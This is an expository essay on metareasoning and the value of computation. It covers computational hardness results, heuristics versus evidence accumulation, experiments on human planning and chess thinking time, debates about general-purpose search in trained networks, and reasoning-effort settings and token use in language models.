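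This kind of problem is NP-hard even when each test has only one possible result in each situation. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a fixed number of sets from a list can together include every member of a group. Here, each set contains the wrong explanations that one test eliminates, and the agent needs a few tests that together eliminate them all.

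When chance can affect the results, as it does for the robot, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Those problems include everything in NP, and most computer scientists think some of them are harder than any problem in NP. The proof uses a game in which a player sets one variable, the next is set at random, and so on, and the player wants certain conditions to hold at the end. The player needs a plan that covers every random outcome, just as the robot needs one that covers every test result. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this hardness result their most significant.

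### What the hardness proofs leave open

A hardness proof is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method can solve every instance of the problem exactly. Most of the instances an agent meets may still be easy. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. Their suggested next steps include looking for exact methods that are usually fast and approximate methods that are always fast.

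Some problems are easier to approximate than others. For packing a bag, some quick methods always come within 1% of the best value. For set cover, no quick method can guarantee to stay within any fixed multiple of the smallest number of sets, unless every problem in NP has a quick solution. An agent that has to identify its situation may therefore sometimes run many more tests than it needs. But this limit again applies to the worst case, and a quick method may do much better on the problems that usually come up.

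All three proofs also give the agent a fixed amount of time, whereas under the VOC rule it pays for the time it uses. Conitzer and Sandholm leave the case where time has a price for later research. Replacing the deadline with a price would make the newspaper company's problem easy, because the company could decide about each city separately. In the 16-minute example, at 50 cents a minute all three algorithms are worth running to the end, since they save $4, $5 and $6 and cost $3.50, $4.50 and $5.50. At 56 cents only the first is worth running. The mining robot's problem couldn't be divided this way, because the robot digs at only one site, so what it learns about silver changes the value of testing for copper.

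These results make it very unlikely that capable reasoners share an exact method for choosing computations, at least on large problems. They could still share the standard and approximate it, for instance with a learned selector that replaces most of the calculation with a quick prediction. The proofs give no reason to think that they would all choose the same approximation.

### How many strategies to keep

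An agent can also reduce the computing it spends on choosing by having fewer strategies to choose from. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) consider an agent that has several "systems", each doing a different amount of computing, and decides only which one to use. For both a single choice between two options and a planning problem (a Markov decision process), they find that the best number of systems depends on how much the environment varies and how much computing it takes to choose between systems.

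*A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021) applies this idea to a popular account of the human mind, in which a fast, error-prone system works alongside a slow, accurate one. It argues that a mind might have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93" because having more systems makes it more flexible, but choosing between them takes time and effort.

An invented example shows how the two considerations interact. A clerk answers questions, and each correct answer earns her 4 cents, 60 cents or $2, with the three amounts equally common. Her time is worth 1 cent a second. She could have up to three ways of answering:

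| System | Correct | Time | Net value at 4 cents | At 60 cents | At $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | None | 2 | 30 | 100 |
| Quick check | 75% | 5 seconds | −2 | 40 | 145 |
| Careful analysis | 95% | 20 seconds | −16.2 | 37 | 170 |

Her best single system is careful analysis, which earns her 63.6 cents per question on average. The best pair is guessing and careful analysis. If she uses the better of the two each time, she earns 69.7 cents before subtracting the cost of choosing. With all three systems, she would earn 70.7 cents.

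The second system therefore gains her about 6 cents, and the third gains her 1 cent. If each additional system raises the cost of choosing by 3 cents, she should have two. She should have three if the increase is less than 1 cent, and only one if it is more than 6 cents. If every question were worth 60 cents, she should do the quick check every time and spend nothing on choosing.

In this example, the best pair is one system that doesn't deliberate and another that is slow and accurate. Milli and colleagues likewise find that when two systems are best, one is fast but error-prone and the other is slow but accurate. According to *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, the fast system shouldn't deliberate at all under a plausible range of conditions. If so, agents in quite different environments might divide work between two systems in this way, even if they differed over which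 problems deserved careful analysis.

The case for few systems is strongest when each additional system makes choosing harder. If the clerk paid a flat 3 cents to look at the stakes, however many systems she had, she should keep all three, because she would earn 67.7 cents after the fee, compared with 63.6 cents from careful analysis alone. But she may be able to recognise only the 4-cent questions and not tell the other two kinds apart. In that case she has no use for the quick check, because on those two kinds she would earn an average of 92.5 cents with it and 103.5 cents with careful analysis.

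### One sample or several

A single procedure can also run for different lengths of time. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider people who decide by imagining how things might turn out. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine the traffic, with each pattern coming to mind as often as she expects it to occur. She then takes the route that is better in most of the cases she imagined. Each imagined case is a sample. Statisticians who use this method often draw hundreds or thousands of samples, but a driver has less time.

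Vul and colleagues assume that the probability that the bridge is better is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she worked out this probability exactly, she would be right 75% of the time on average. She would be right 50% of the time with no samples and about 67% with one, so a single sample provides most of the possible improvement. In the next table, a sample takes one second and carrying out a decision takes five. A right choice gains one point and a wrong choice loses one.

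| Samples per decision | Right choices | Seconds per decision | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 6 | 200 |
| 3 | 70% | 8 | 180 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 10 | 154 |
| 9 | 72.7% | 14 | 117 |

With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If wrong choices cost nothing, it can even be best to guess. When a sample takes as long as acting, someone who guesses makes twice as many decisions as someone who draws one sample, and she gets half of them right. (The paper says sampling becomes worthwhile once acting takes twice as long as a sample, but its assumptions imply three times.)

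An agent that plans to draw five samples can stop early if the first three agree, so Vul and colleagues also tested agents that stop when one option leads by a set number of samples, and agents that stop when either option reaches a set total. With the best settings, these agents used about as many samples on average as agents that always draw a fixed number, and earned only slightly more. Deciding when to stop therefore adds little when all the decisions are of one kind and each sample takes the same known amount of time.

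Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, shows that this can change when the problems vary. In his simulations, agents face randomly generated decisions with payoffs between 0 and 100. The cost of a sample averages 1.5 but varies from one decision to the next. Seven agents always draw the same number of samples. An eighth looks at the cost and draws 1 sample if it is above 2.5, then 2, 4, 9 or 15 as it falls. This agent sets the number before it starts and doesn't stop early. It also pays the price of one extra sample for making the choice. The average results over 100,000 runs include:

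| Agent | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Always 1 sample | 65.6 |
| Always 2 | 67.4 |
| Always 3 | 67.4 |
| Always 5 | 65.9 |
| Always 9 | 61.1 |
| Adjusts to the cost | 68.5 |

Adjusting the number of samples helps because the better number depends on what each sample costs. Adding back the average cost of the samples gives a return before costs of about 74.6 for nine samples and 70.4 for two. If each sample costs 0.2, nine are better, leaving 72.8 after costs compared with 70 for two. If each costs 3, two are better, leaving 64.4 compared with 47.6 for nine.

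The size of the adjusting agent's advantage is uncertain. The agent averaged 70.6 when choosing was free, and Icard infers that it would still win if choosing cost 3 every time. But a charge that should have averaged 1.5 lowered its payoff by 2.1, so a charge of 3 might eliminate its lead. The paper's sample costs also come from normal distributions with means as low as 0, and it doesn't mention excluding negative costs. If they were left in, about 13% of the costs would be negative, and an agent that draws 15 samples at those times would gain points from each sample. That would add about one point per decision on average, roughly the size of the adjusting agent's lead.

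Still, the reasoning behind the result is sound, and it fits the finding that the best number of systems depends on how much the environment varies. The simulation also weakens the case for having only a few strategies. The adjusting agent chooses among five settings using a single number, so adding a sixth would require almost no extra computation.

Another of Icard's simulations compares calculating with looking things up. The agents see a series of objects and then predict a hidden feature of a new one. A "reflex" agent goes by how often each feature has occurred in identical objects, and guesses if it has seen none. A more elaborate agent keeps track of ten possible ways to group the objects. After three objects, the elaborate agent is right 60.8% of the time and the reflex agent 56.1%. After 30, the scores are 66.2% and 65.4%. An agent that always had 30 examples might do best with the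 simple look-up, since the calculation adds less than a percentage point by then, but the calculation would be more useful to an agent that sometimes had to decide after three.

### Who fits the toolbox to its environment

Defenders of the toolbox could reply that an agent with well-fitted heuristics hardly has to choose. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, a 2021 paper in the journal *Synthese*, describes the appeal of this view. People clearly can use simple heuristics, and it seems they ought to when the heuristics are accurate and take little effort. So people appear to be able to do everything that rationality requires.

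But something has to fit the heuristics to the environment first. *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues) points out that Gigerenzer and his colleagues attribute this fit to evolution. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) argues that this only moves an intractable problem, meaning one with no quick general solution, from the individual to evolution. The paper makes the same objection to theories in which the mind makes the best use of limited resources, and to theories in which it consists of many specialised modules.

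Suppose a species meets many kinds of problem, and there are 100 possible heuristics, each of which works for some of these kinds. A brain has room for 20 heuristics. Deciding whether any set of 20 covers every kind of problem is a set-cover problem, as is deciding whether a few tests can eliminate every wrong explanation. There are about 5 × 10^20 sets of 20 to consider, and in the worst case no quick method will find one that works.

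Evolution only has to find a toolbox that works better than those of competitors, not the best one, and it has had a very long time to search. Individuals then inherit the result without repeating the search. This is a reasonable answer, and a defender of a general method can also give it. A quick way to estimate the value of computation can be inherited too, and it only has to be good enough. If worst-case hardness is an objection to the general method, it is also an objection to the fitted toolbox.

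Settling for a good enough toolbox also makes convergence less likely. Evolution works by modifying what a species already has, so two species that face the same problems could end up with different sets of heuristics that work about equally well. An inherited toolbox suits the environment in which it evolved. If that environment changes within an individual's lifetime, the individual has to do some of the adapting itself, and choosing between heuristics then takes computation that the toolbox was supposed to save.

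## What people do

People decide differently when circumstances change. They look up fewer facts when each fact costs money, and chess players think longer over positions where more thought would improve the move. Someone who switched between separate methods would do this, and so would someone who kept adjusting a single method. The two are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same choices.

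### One process that looks like several

Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger from four cues: a regional government, a top-division football team, a university and an airport. If the cues are independent and have the same validities as before, they favour a city at odds of 9, 5.7, 3 and 2.3 to 1, respectively. She looks them up in that order, keeping a running total of the evidence, and stops when the odds for either city reach a threshold or she runs out of cues. Psychologists call this evidence accumulation.

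City A has the football team, and City B has the university and the airport. Her running total is then:

| Cue | Which city has it | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regional government | Neither | Even |
| Football team | A | 5.7 to 1 for A |
| University | B | 1.9 to 1 for A |
| Airport | B | 1.2 to 1 for B |

If her threshold is 2 to 1, she stops at the football team and answers City A. If it is 20 to 1, she never reaches it, so she looks up everything and answers City B.

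At any threshold up to 2.3 to 1, one cue is always enough, and she behaves exactly like someone using take-the-best. Above 153 to 1, even three cues that agree aren't enough, so she always looks up all four and weighs them. One process can therefore produce the same behavior as both a heuristic and the thorough strategy that psychologists usually contrast with it. Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins proposed a model of this kind in 2004. The following year Ben Newell compared the idea to an adjustable spanner, which fits many sizes of bolt and replaces a set of fixed spanners.

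Thresholds in the middle are the most confusing for an observer. At 5 to 1, she stops if the first cue that separates the cities is the regional government or the football team, but goes on to the airport if it is the university. Someone watching her might conclude that she uses take-the-best for some pairs and a more careful strategy for the rest, although she applies the same threshold to every pair.

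Binz and colleagues describe two sets of experiments in which researchers reached opposite conclusions about very similar behaviour. Both used the weather prediction task, in which people see combinations of tarot cards and learn from feedback whether each combination means sun or rain. In 2002, Gluck and colleagues found that a simple heuristic, which learns only from cards that appear alone, gave the best overall fit for 85% of participants. In 2006, Lagnado and colleagues found that a strategy combining all the cards best described 86%.

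A single accumulation model with an adjustable threshold can't imitate every strategy, though. Suppose City A has the regional government, while City B has the university and the airport. Equal weighting picks City B, by two cues to one. A judge who accumulates evidence picks City A at every threshold, because the odds for A start at 9 to 1 and never fall below 1.3 to 1. To match equal weighting, the model would need different cue weights as well as a different threshold, and a model with several adjustable parts is harder to distinguish from a set of separate strategies.

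### When people stop looking

The two accounts differ most clearly in when they predict people will stop looking for cues. A person using take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates the options, however weak it is, while a person who accumulates evidence continues after a weak cue and stops after a strong one.

Söllner and Bröder (2016), in *Toolbox or Adjustable Spanner?*, compared the two metaphors in decisions with several attributes. Binz and colleagues report that people in the study adjusted how long they searched to the evidence they had gathered so far. Söllner and Bröder took this as support for evidence accumulation and against heuristics such as take-the-best. Newell and Lee (2011) had found a similar result. People differed a lot from one another, but a model that samples evidence step by step fitted them better than take-the-best, a weighted sum of the cues, or a model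 that selects between strategies.

This is good evidence against take-the-best as a fixed habit, but weaker evidence against toolboxes in general, because a defender can add rules. For instance, a rule that stops when two cues agree also makes the length of a search depend on what the search has found. With enough such rules, a toolbox can match an accumulator's stopping points to almost any precision.

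Other results fit a toolbox of strategies better. In experiments by Rieskamp and Otto (2006), people at first preferred to weigh all the cues. Where the best cue outweighed the others combined, they gradually switched to take-the-best. A reanalysis in 2013 found that a mixture of the two strategies described these people better. In choices between gambles, a model in which each person selects rationally from a personal set of strategies has predicted choices better than any single strategy, even when that strategy could differ from person to person. But the comparison included only fixed strategies as rivals, so it doesn't show that the model would beat a single adjustable strategy.

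People also use simpler strategies when information is harder to get. In one experiment, Bröder and Schiffer (2003) classified 72% of participants as using take-the-best when their working memory was under heavy load, compared with 56% when it wasn't. When all the cues are in plain view, people can combine several of them very quickly, and most studies find that few people rely on take-the-best.

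Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, conclude from their experiments that such pressures mainly affect which strategy people choose rather than how they carry it out. If so, weighing several cues isn't much harder than using one, and the heuristic mostly saves people the work of looking up information. That weakens the usual reason for thinking that people need simple strategies, but makes it more important to explain how they choose among strategies.

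The spanner doesn't remove that question either, because something has to set the threshold. A person who sets it at 2 to 1 for cities and 20 to 1 for medical treatments has made two choices much like choosing between tools. An accumulator with a badly set threshold searches too long or too little, just as a person with the wrong heuristic does. The spanner does make the choice simpler, since it requires finding one number on a scale instead of one procedure in a list.

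Several single mechanisms are also possible. *What is adaptive about adaptive decision making?* (2014) proposes one based on parallel constraint satisfaction, in which cues and options form a network whose parts support or inhibit one another until it settles into a stable state. A person who worked this way wouldn't look up one cue after another and then stop. So evidence against the toolbox wouldn't by itself show which general mechanism people have.

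### One way of learning, several strategies

Binz and colleagues approach the problem by asking what a learner with limited resources would come to do. They train a recurrent neural network, a network that carries information forward from one example to the next, on many randomly generated comparison problems. In each problem it sees two options with several numerical attributes, predicts which is better, and then gets feedback. The training minimises

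(prediction error) + β × (description length of the network)

The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network, and β is the penalty per bit. Binz and colleagues measure this length with a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Ortega and colleagues use to measure the effort of deliberation. But for Binz and colleagues it measures the storage a method needs, so a network with a short description can still take a long time to run.

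The strategy the network learns depends on what the problems have in common. If the attributes always come in order of importance, it uses only the top one. If larger values always count in an option's favour, it weights all the attributes equally. If neither is true, it learns a separate weight for each. When Binz and colleagues removed the limit on complexity by setting β to zero, the network favoured the two heuristics in its first few predictions but later often combined attributes in more complex ways. So in these simulations the heuristics needed both a suitable environment and a limit on complexity.

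Students then worked on the same kinds of problem, presented as bets on sports contests between aliens. Each student played 30 rounds and predicted the results of ten contests in each. The aliens' attributes had unknown weights, which stayed fixed within a round and changed between rounds.

| What students knew | Predicted strategy | Best description of the students |
|---|---|---|
| The order of importance | Use the top attribute | Top attribute only: 23 of 28 |
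| Higher values always help | Weight all equally | Equal weighting: 24 of 24 |
| Neither | Weight each separately | Limited learner: 22 of 27 |

The experiment without hints used two attributes instead of four, because many students had done little better than chance with four. For the other two experiments, the table leaves out the limited learner, since its predictions largely overlap with the heuristic's. When Binz and colleagues included the limited learner, it explained the combined data from each experiment better than any other model. It also accounted well for speed, since students whom a simpler network described better tended to answer faster.

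The limited learner did better partly because its rivals lacked information the students had. When students were told that higher values help, it described all but four of them better than equal weighting did, but only because it did better on the first contest of each set. The students already knew that high values were good, while the equal-weighting model had to learn this from feedback. The "ideal observer" in these comparisons didn't use the hints either, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment without hints is a fairer comparison, and the limited learner also described most students best there.

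The students also relied on heuristics when all the information was free and in plain view, which earlier studies had seldom found. Equal weighting described every student in the experiment that tested it. The threshold model can't explain this result without changing its weights.

Binz and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, so no single mechanism produced every strategy. The networks were trained in the same way but ended up as three different procedures, as a toolbox would have. The students learned from a hint which environment they were in. Outside the laboratory they would have to work that out for themselves, and the model doesn't explain how.

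A simple model that selects between strategies best described only one student in the three experiments. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people select between strategies, because the kind of hint stayed the same throughout each experiment, so students had little reason to switch.

### Watching people plan

A choice reveals little about the thinking behind it, so a task called Mouselab-MDP makes people do part of their planning with a mouse. The player moves a cartoon spider three steps through a branching web. Each of 16 points on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10, with all four values equally likely. Clicking on a point reveals its value but takes three seconds, and the player can stop clicking and move at any time. There are only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so the clicks reveal far more than the route does about how someone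 plans.

The task is also a metalevel decision process in which every click is a computation, so the researchers could calculate the best policy for any cost per click and compare people's clicks with it.

An invented example shows what that policy has to take into account. The player has seen all of one route, which is worth 15, and all but one point of a rival route. If the points she has seen on the rival add up to 5, the last one can at best produce a tie, so clicking to reveal it is worth nothing. If they add up to 10, the rival wins only when the last point is worth 10, and the click gains her 1.25 on average. If they add up to 15, the average gain is 3.75. The value of the click depends on the gap between the two best routes. When there are other routes she hasn't explored, the best route's total also matters, because a high total is harder to beat.

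In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. They averaged 0.92 points less per round than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have. Much like the best policy, they usually explored whichever route looked best at the time (82% of clicks, compared with 52% for random clicking).

People were less accurate at deciding when to stop. They were more likely to stop when the gap between routes was larger and when the best route was worth more, as they should have been. But the gap affected them only about a third as strongly as it affected the best policy, while the value of the best route affected them almost as strongly as it affected that policy. General carelessness would have weakened both effects. People seem to have behaved somewhat more like Simon's satisficer, who accepts a good enough option without comparing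 it with the next best.

The researchers also tested 48 heuristic models, which combined three orders of search with different rules for cutting it short. The best policy described 45 of the 95 participants most closely, a version of "explore the most promising route first" described 41, and other models described nine. Exploring the most promising route first earns nearly as much as the best policy on these problems, so this experiment couldn't clearly distinguish the two.

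The second experiment could test whether people adapt their search to the environment, because it changed where the large gains and losses were. Nearly 300 people each played in one of three environments. When the extremes were at the start of each route, the best policy was to check the first point of every route. When they were at the end, the best policy was to follow one route all the way before trying another. When they could be anywhere, the best policy was to explore the most promising route. In each environment, people leaned towards the strategy that suited it. A single fixed search heuristic can't explain all three patterns, but the best policy predicts them when only the description of the environment is changed.

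People departed from the best policy most clearly when they could click on any point in any order. When gains and losses varied equally across the web, 92% of their clicks followed on from a point they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the best policy. This preference for planning forwards barely lowered their performance. When the largest gains and losses were at the end of the routes, they usually looked there first instead.

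The forward habit also appeared when people planned a road trip and had to type in city names to see hotel prices. They broke it in only 7% of searches, and did so more often when the benefit was greater. Across all four experiments, the best policy (with an allowance for this habit where people could search in any order) predicted behaviour better than the heuristic models in seven of eight environments, and it had fewer adjustable settings.

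People are very unlikely to apply the VOC rule exactly in their heads, because finding the best policy that way takes an enormous amount of calculation even for these small webs. The most obvious shortcut, the myopic value of computation, generally predicted their clicks poorly. The heuristics improved a lot when the researchers gave them better stopping rules, which took account of the full range of possible rewards, and in two cases they predicted clicks best. People's behaviour was close to what the rule requires, but how they managed it is unknown.

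The task was also favourable because the screen kept every revealed value in view, so players didn't have to remember them, and because players got immediate feedback over many rounds. Waiting three seconds for a click may lead people to plan more deliberately than they would in their heads.

### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players have to remember their own calculations, and nobody tells them which thoughts were worthwhile. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.49 million games from the website Lichess, with about 519 million moves. They left out openings and very late moves.

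The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate what thinking was worth in each position. They compared the move Stockfish picks after its shallowest search (depth 1) with the best move it finds in a deep search (depth 15). The benefit of computation is the difference between the two moves in the probability of winning, ignoring the clock, as estimated by the deep search. If the shallow search finds the best move, the benefit is zero.

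Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, under all 11 time limits in the data. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, or about 1.1% of the starting time in both cases.

This measure assumes that players know what they will discover by thinking. Russek and colleagues therefore calculated an expected benefit, which treats the value of each move as uncertain until the player has thought about it. Suppose two moves seem at first to give winning chances of 50% and 48%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Finding out their true values would raise the player's chances by 4.7 points on average. If the weaker move had seemed to give 20%, it would raise them by less than 0.1. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did.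 Players thought longer when the expected benefit was high, even if the obvious move turned out to be right.

Stronger players matched their thinking time to its benefit more closely than weaker ones, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. Within a single game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was also weak, mostly around 0.1 to 0.2. Even a weak tendency shows up clearly in averages over so many moves, but a player who followed it could still waste a great deal of time. Other research on millions of Lichess moves found that players adjust their attention less than would be optimal.

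The cost of time provides a harder test. Russek and colleagues measured how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down, and worked out how long a player should be willing to think for a given benefit. The answer should rise with the benefit, but by less and less, and average thinking times followed this pattern. (They note that reaction times follow similar curves in many tasks for other reasons.)

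But the ideal player should also speed up as time runs out, and its pace should depend on how much time is left, regardless of the game's time limit. Real players adjusted less to the time left and were slowest in the middle of the game. They also played at different speeds under different time limits, even when the time left and the benefit of thinking were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn and reuse a typical thinking time for each kind of position under each time limit.

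That would be a compiled policy, and even a fairly crude one could produce the main result. A player who doubles her usual time when there are several captures to consider never estimates the benefit of thinking longer. She would still tend to think longer where it helps, as long as positions with several captures are the ones where a quick look misleads. The chess data rule out a fixed time per move, but they don't distinguish estimating the value of thinking from following a few good rules like this one. Russek and colleagues leave that question to future work.

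### Does skill at allocating effort transfer?

Someone who gets better at dividing effort in one task should also improve in tasks that look quite different if people have one general selector, but should have to start again if people learn a separate selector for each task. Transfer between tasks would therefore be some of the most useful evidence on whether people have a general method, but the experiments above provide only indirect evidence of it.

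Binz and colleagues checked whether students improved over time. Students got better within each set of ten contests, as they learned what mattered for those aliens, but they didn't get measurably better from one set to the next, over 30 sets, in any of the three experiments. If they had room to improve, this suggests that people are also unlikely to carry lessons from chess to shopping. But the students may have had little left to learn, because the hints told some of them what the sets had in common, and they may have arrived with good habits for this kind of problem.

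People did generalise in Lieder and Griffiths's sorting experiment, where practice on short lists helped them choose methods for longer ones, but the task and the two methods stayed the same. The habit of planning forwards is more general, since it appeared in both the spider's web and the road trip. The researchers think people bring it from everyday planning, where they often can't know what lies two steps ahead without first considering the step before. If so, people transferred a heuristic, namely a default order of search. We can infer little from this about whether they carry over a skill at judging how much search is worthwhile.

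The way chess players pace themselves is evidence against convergence on one general method. Their habits seem to be tied to the time limit, even within chess, which many of them have played for years. If they applied one general estimate of the value of time, they should treat ten seconds left on the clock the same way in a three-minute game as in a ten-minute game.

A direct test would train people on one task and measure them on another. Half of a group could practise the spider task with feedback about when they should have stopped clicking, while the other half practised moving the spider with every value visible. Everyone would then judge cities from cues that cost money to look up. The two tasks share no content, but both require the player to stop when another look isn't worth its price. If people use one general selector, the first half should stop at better points when judging cities.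 If they use separate selectors, the two halves should not differ. If they use a selector that relies on learned features, the training should transfer only if they notice something the tasks have in common, such as a narrow gap between the best two options.

Intelligence, motivation or patience could lead people who allocate effort well in one task to do so in another, even if each task had its own selector. A correlation between tasks therefore wouldn't be enough to show a general method, which is why half the group has to receive different training. A failure to transfer wouldn't rule out a general method either, since people might have one and not realise that the second task called for it.

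Telling the spanner from the toolbox would take a different experiment, one that follows the same person while the price of information rises in small steps. In the cities example, an accumulator's threshold should fall gradually from above 153 to 1 to below 2.3 to 1. Along the way, at a threshold like 5 to 1, she should stop after seeing the football team alone but not after seeing the university alone. A person with only two tools, take-the-best and weighing everything, should jump from one to the other and never show that pattern. The researchers would have to analyze each person separately, because the average of a hundred people who jump at different prices looks like a smooth curve. They would also have to list the tools before seeing the data. Otherwise they could add a tool for every step of the curve, and the two theories would again make the same predictions.

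## What trained AI systems do

Researchers can change an AI system's training data or reward and see whether it divides its effort differently, but they can't rerun the upbringing that gave a chess player her habits. Before anyone had run such experiments on language models, some researchers argued about what training ought to produce.

### A search for any goal

In August 2022 the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that systems trained on varied problems will tend to learn general-purpose search, which he describes as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. The process needn't generate complete plans and throw out the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery shop might find a free hour in her calendar and then pick the shop nearest to where she'll be.

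Fast search needs heuristics, which are specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, is a good guide for a driver but useless to someone moderating an online debate. Wentworth argues that some ways of producing heuristics are nevertheless general. The best understood is problem relaxation, in which a reasoner ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses its solution as a guide to the original.

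In an invented example, a driver wants the shortest route to a city and can go through either of two towns. She relaxes the problem by pretending that she could drive from each town in a straight line to the city.

| First town | Road to the town | Straight line from there to the city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill town | 50 km | 38 km | 88 km |
| River town | 30 km | 100 km | 130 km |

No road is shorter than a straight line, so a route through each town must be at least as long as that town's total. She looks beyond the hill town first and finds a 40 km road to the city, which gives her a 90 km route. Any route through the river town must be at least 130 km, so she can stop without looking at any roads beyond it. The search algorithm A* works this way. If she had always continued from the nearest town, she would have started with the river town.

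The same method works for any destination on the map. Wentworth thinks this is typical, because an environment's constraints stay the same whatever someone's goal is. A person short of time can plan meetings, holidays and workouts by first finding a slot in her calendar. Todd and Gigerenzer also tie heuristics to environments, but on Wentworth's view one procedure could produce those heuristics as needed.

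He gives two more reasons to expect a single procedure. First, search problems contain smaller search problems. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle may look for a route to Sacramento on the way, and the same procedure can find it with different endpoints. Second, training favours compact solutions. A neural network has many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a compact program fixes only some of them. In a tiny network with 100 parameters and ten possible values for each, a program that fixes 40 parameters can occur in 10^60 ways, while one that fixes 60 can occur in only 10^40, so training is more likely to find the smaller program. One general search should take fewer parameters than a separate routine for every kind of problem.

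This argument is about how a system finds plans and doesn't address how long it should search. A* has a stopping rule that guarantees the shortest route, but the rule doesn't account for whether a slightly shorter route is worth another minute of searching. Trained systems could therefore search the same way and still differ in when they stop.

### Whether training favours compactness

Wentworth was answering Ivan Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, which criticized the argument from compactness. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the network's parameters a little in the direction that reduces its errors. Vendrov uses "search" more narrowly than Wentworth, to mean a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best.

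Vendrov's main point is that a short program can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program. It needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different numbers. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, works with a fixed amount of computation, which in Vendrov's illustration is at most 50 steps in sequence and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A network that uses some of this to evaluate candidates has less left for producing a good direct response. He therefore expects training to produce something more like a bundle of heuristics, except on problems with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random.

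Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov thinks human problem-solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and get most of their results from abstraction and analogy, which he wouldn't call very search-like. Wentworth would, because this approach solves a wide range of problems.

The dispute over compactness is partly substantive. One commenter on the post defended a version of the parameter-counting argument, in which simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible networks, so training that starts at a random point tends to find them. Vendrov replied with the example of a network made of a single square matrix. Each simple behaviour may take up more of the space than any one complicated behaviour, but there are so many complicated ones that a random matrix almost certainly has one of them. The example shows that the argument needs further assumptions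 about networks and their behaviour. Neither side had evidence about whether those assumptions hold for the large networks people train.

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering, have since greatly loosened the limit on steps that Vendrov relied on. A language model takes a limited number of steps to write each token, which is a word or part of a word. But a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens and use what it has written, so it can take many more steps before answering. Training can now also shape how many steps the model takes, and anyone can count them.

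### Who sets the effort

Developers let users choose how much a model thinks. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) describes how the main controls work. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models choose an effort level from "none" to "max" and pay for reasoning tokens as output tokens. Google's Gemini has a thinking level, and the lowest setting minimizes delay and cost. The open models have similar controls and often default to the highest level.

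A router can also make the choice. The router in GPT-5, a consumer product, performs algorithm selection by sending each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. Anthropic, by contrast, is replacing the fixed budget of thinking tokens that users used to specify with an adaptive effort setting on its newest models, according to the consultancy report *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026).

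The effort setting can greatly affect cost. In one condition of *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's costs were nearly 30 times higher at low effort than at minimal effort, and more than 100 times higher at medium. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the cost of the median run with reasoning switched on. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 spent about $3.30 on reasoning for every dollar of other costs at the "high" setting and $5.90 at the setting above it. The paper concludes that higher effort often improves accuracy only slightly.

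A user who applied the VOC rule would often choose a lower setting. But she usually has to choose before she knows how hard the question is, so the result depends heavily on how the model then divides its tokens between easy and hard questions.

### Harder problems and longer traces

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems, drawn from seven types. They timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends heavily on the hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). The models tended to use more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across the seven types.

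The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on seven points, with arithmetic as the least demanding task and, as the most demanding, puzzles in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Almost any system that wrote out its working would use more tokens on the puzzles than on the arithmetic. The correlation of 0.57 is more informative. It means that token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times.

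Longer questions could produce some of this match, since they take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checks for this in problems where people infer the best explanation of some facts. Problem length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After controlling for length, the number of tokens the open model gpt-oss-120b used still correlated positively with people's response times.

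The pattern also holds across many more models. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty for essentially every model. (The count includes the question itself, so longer questions may again explain part of the rise.)

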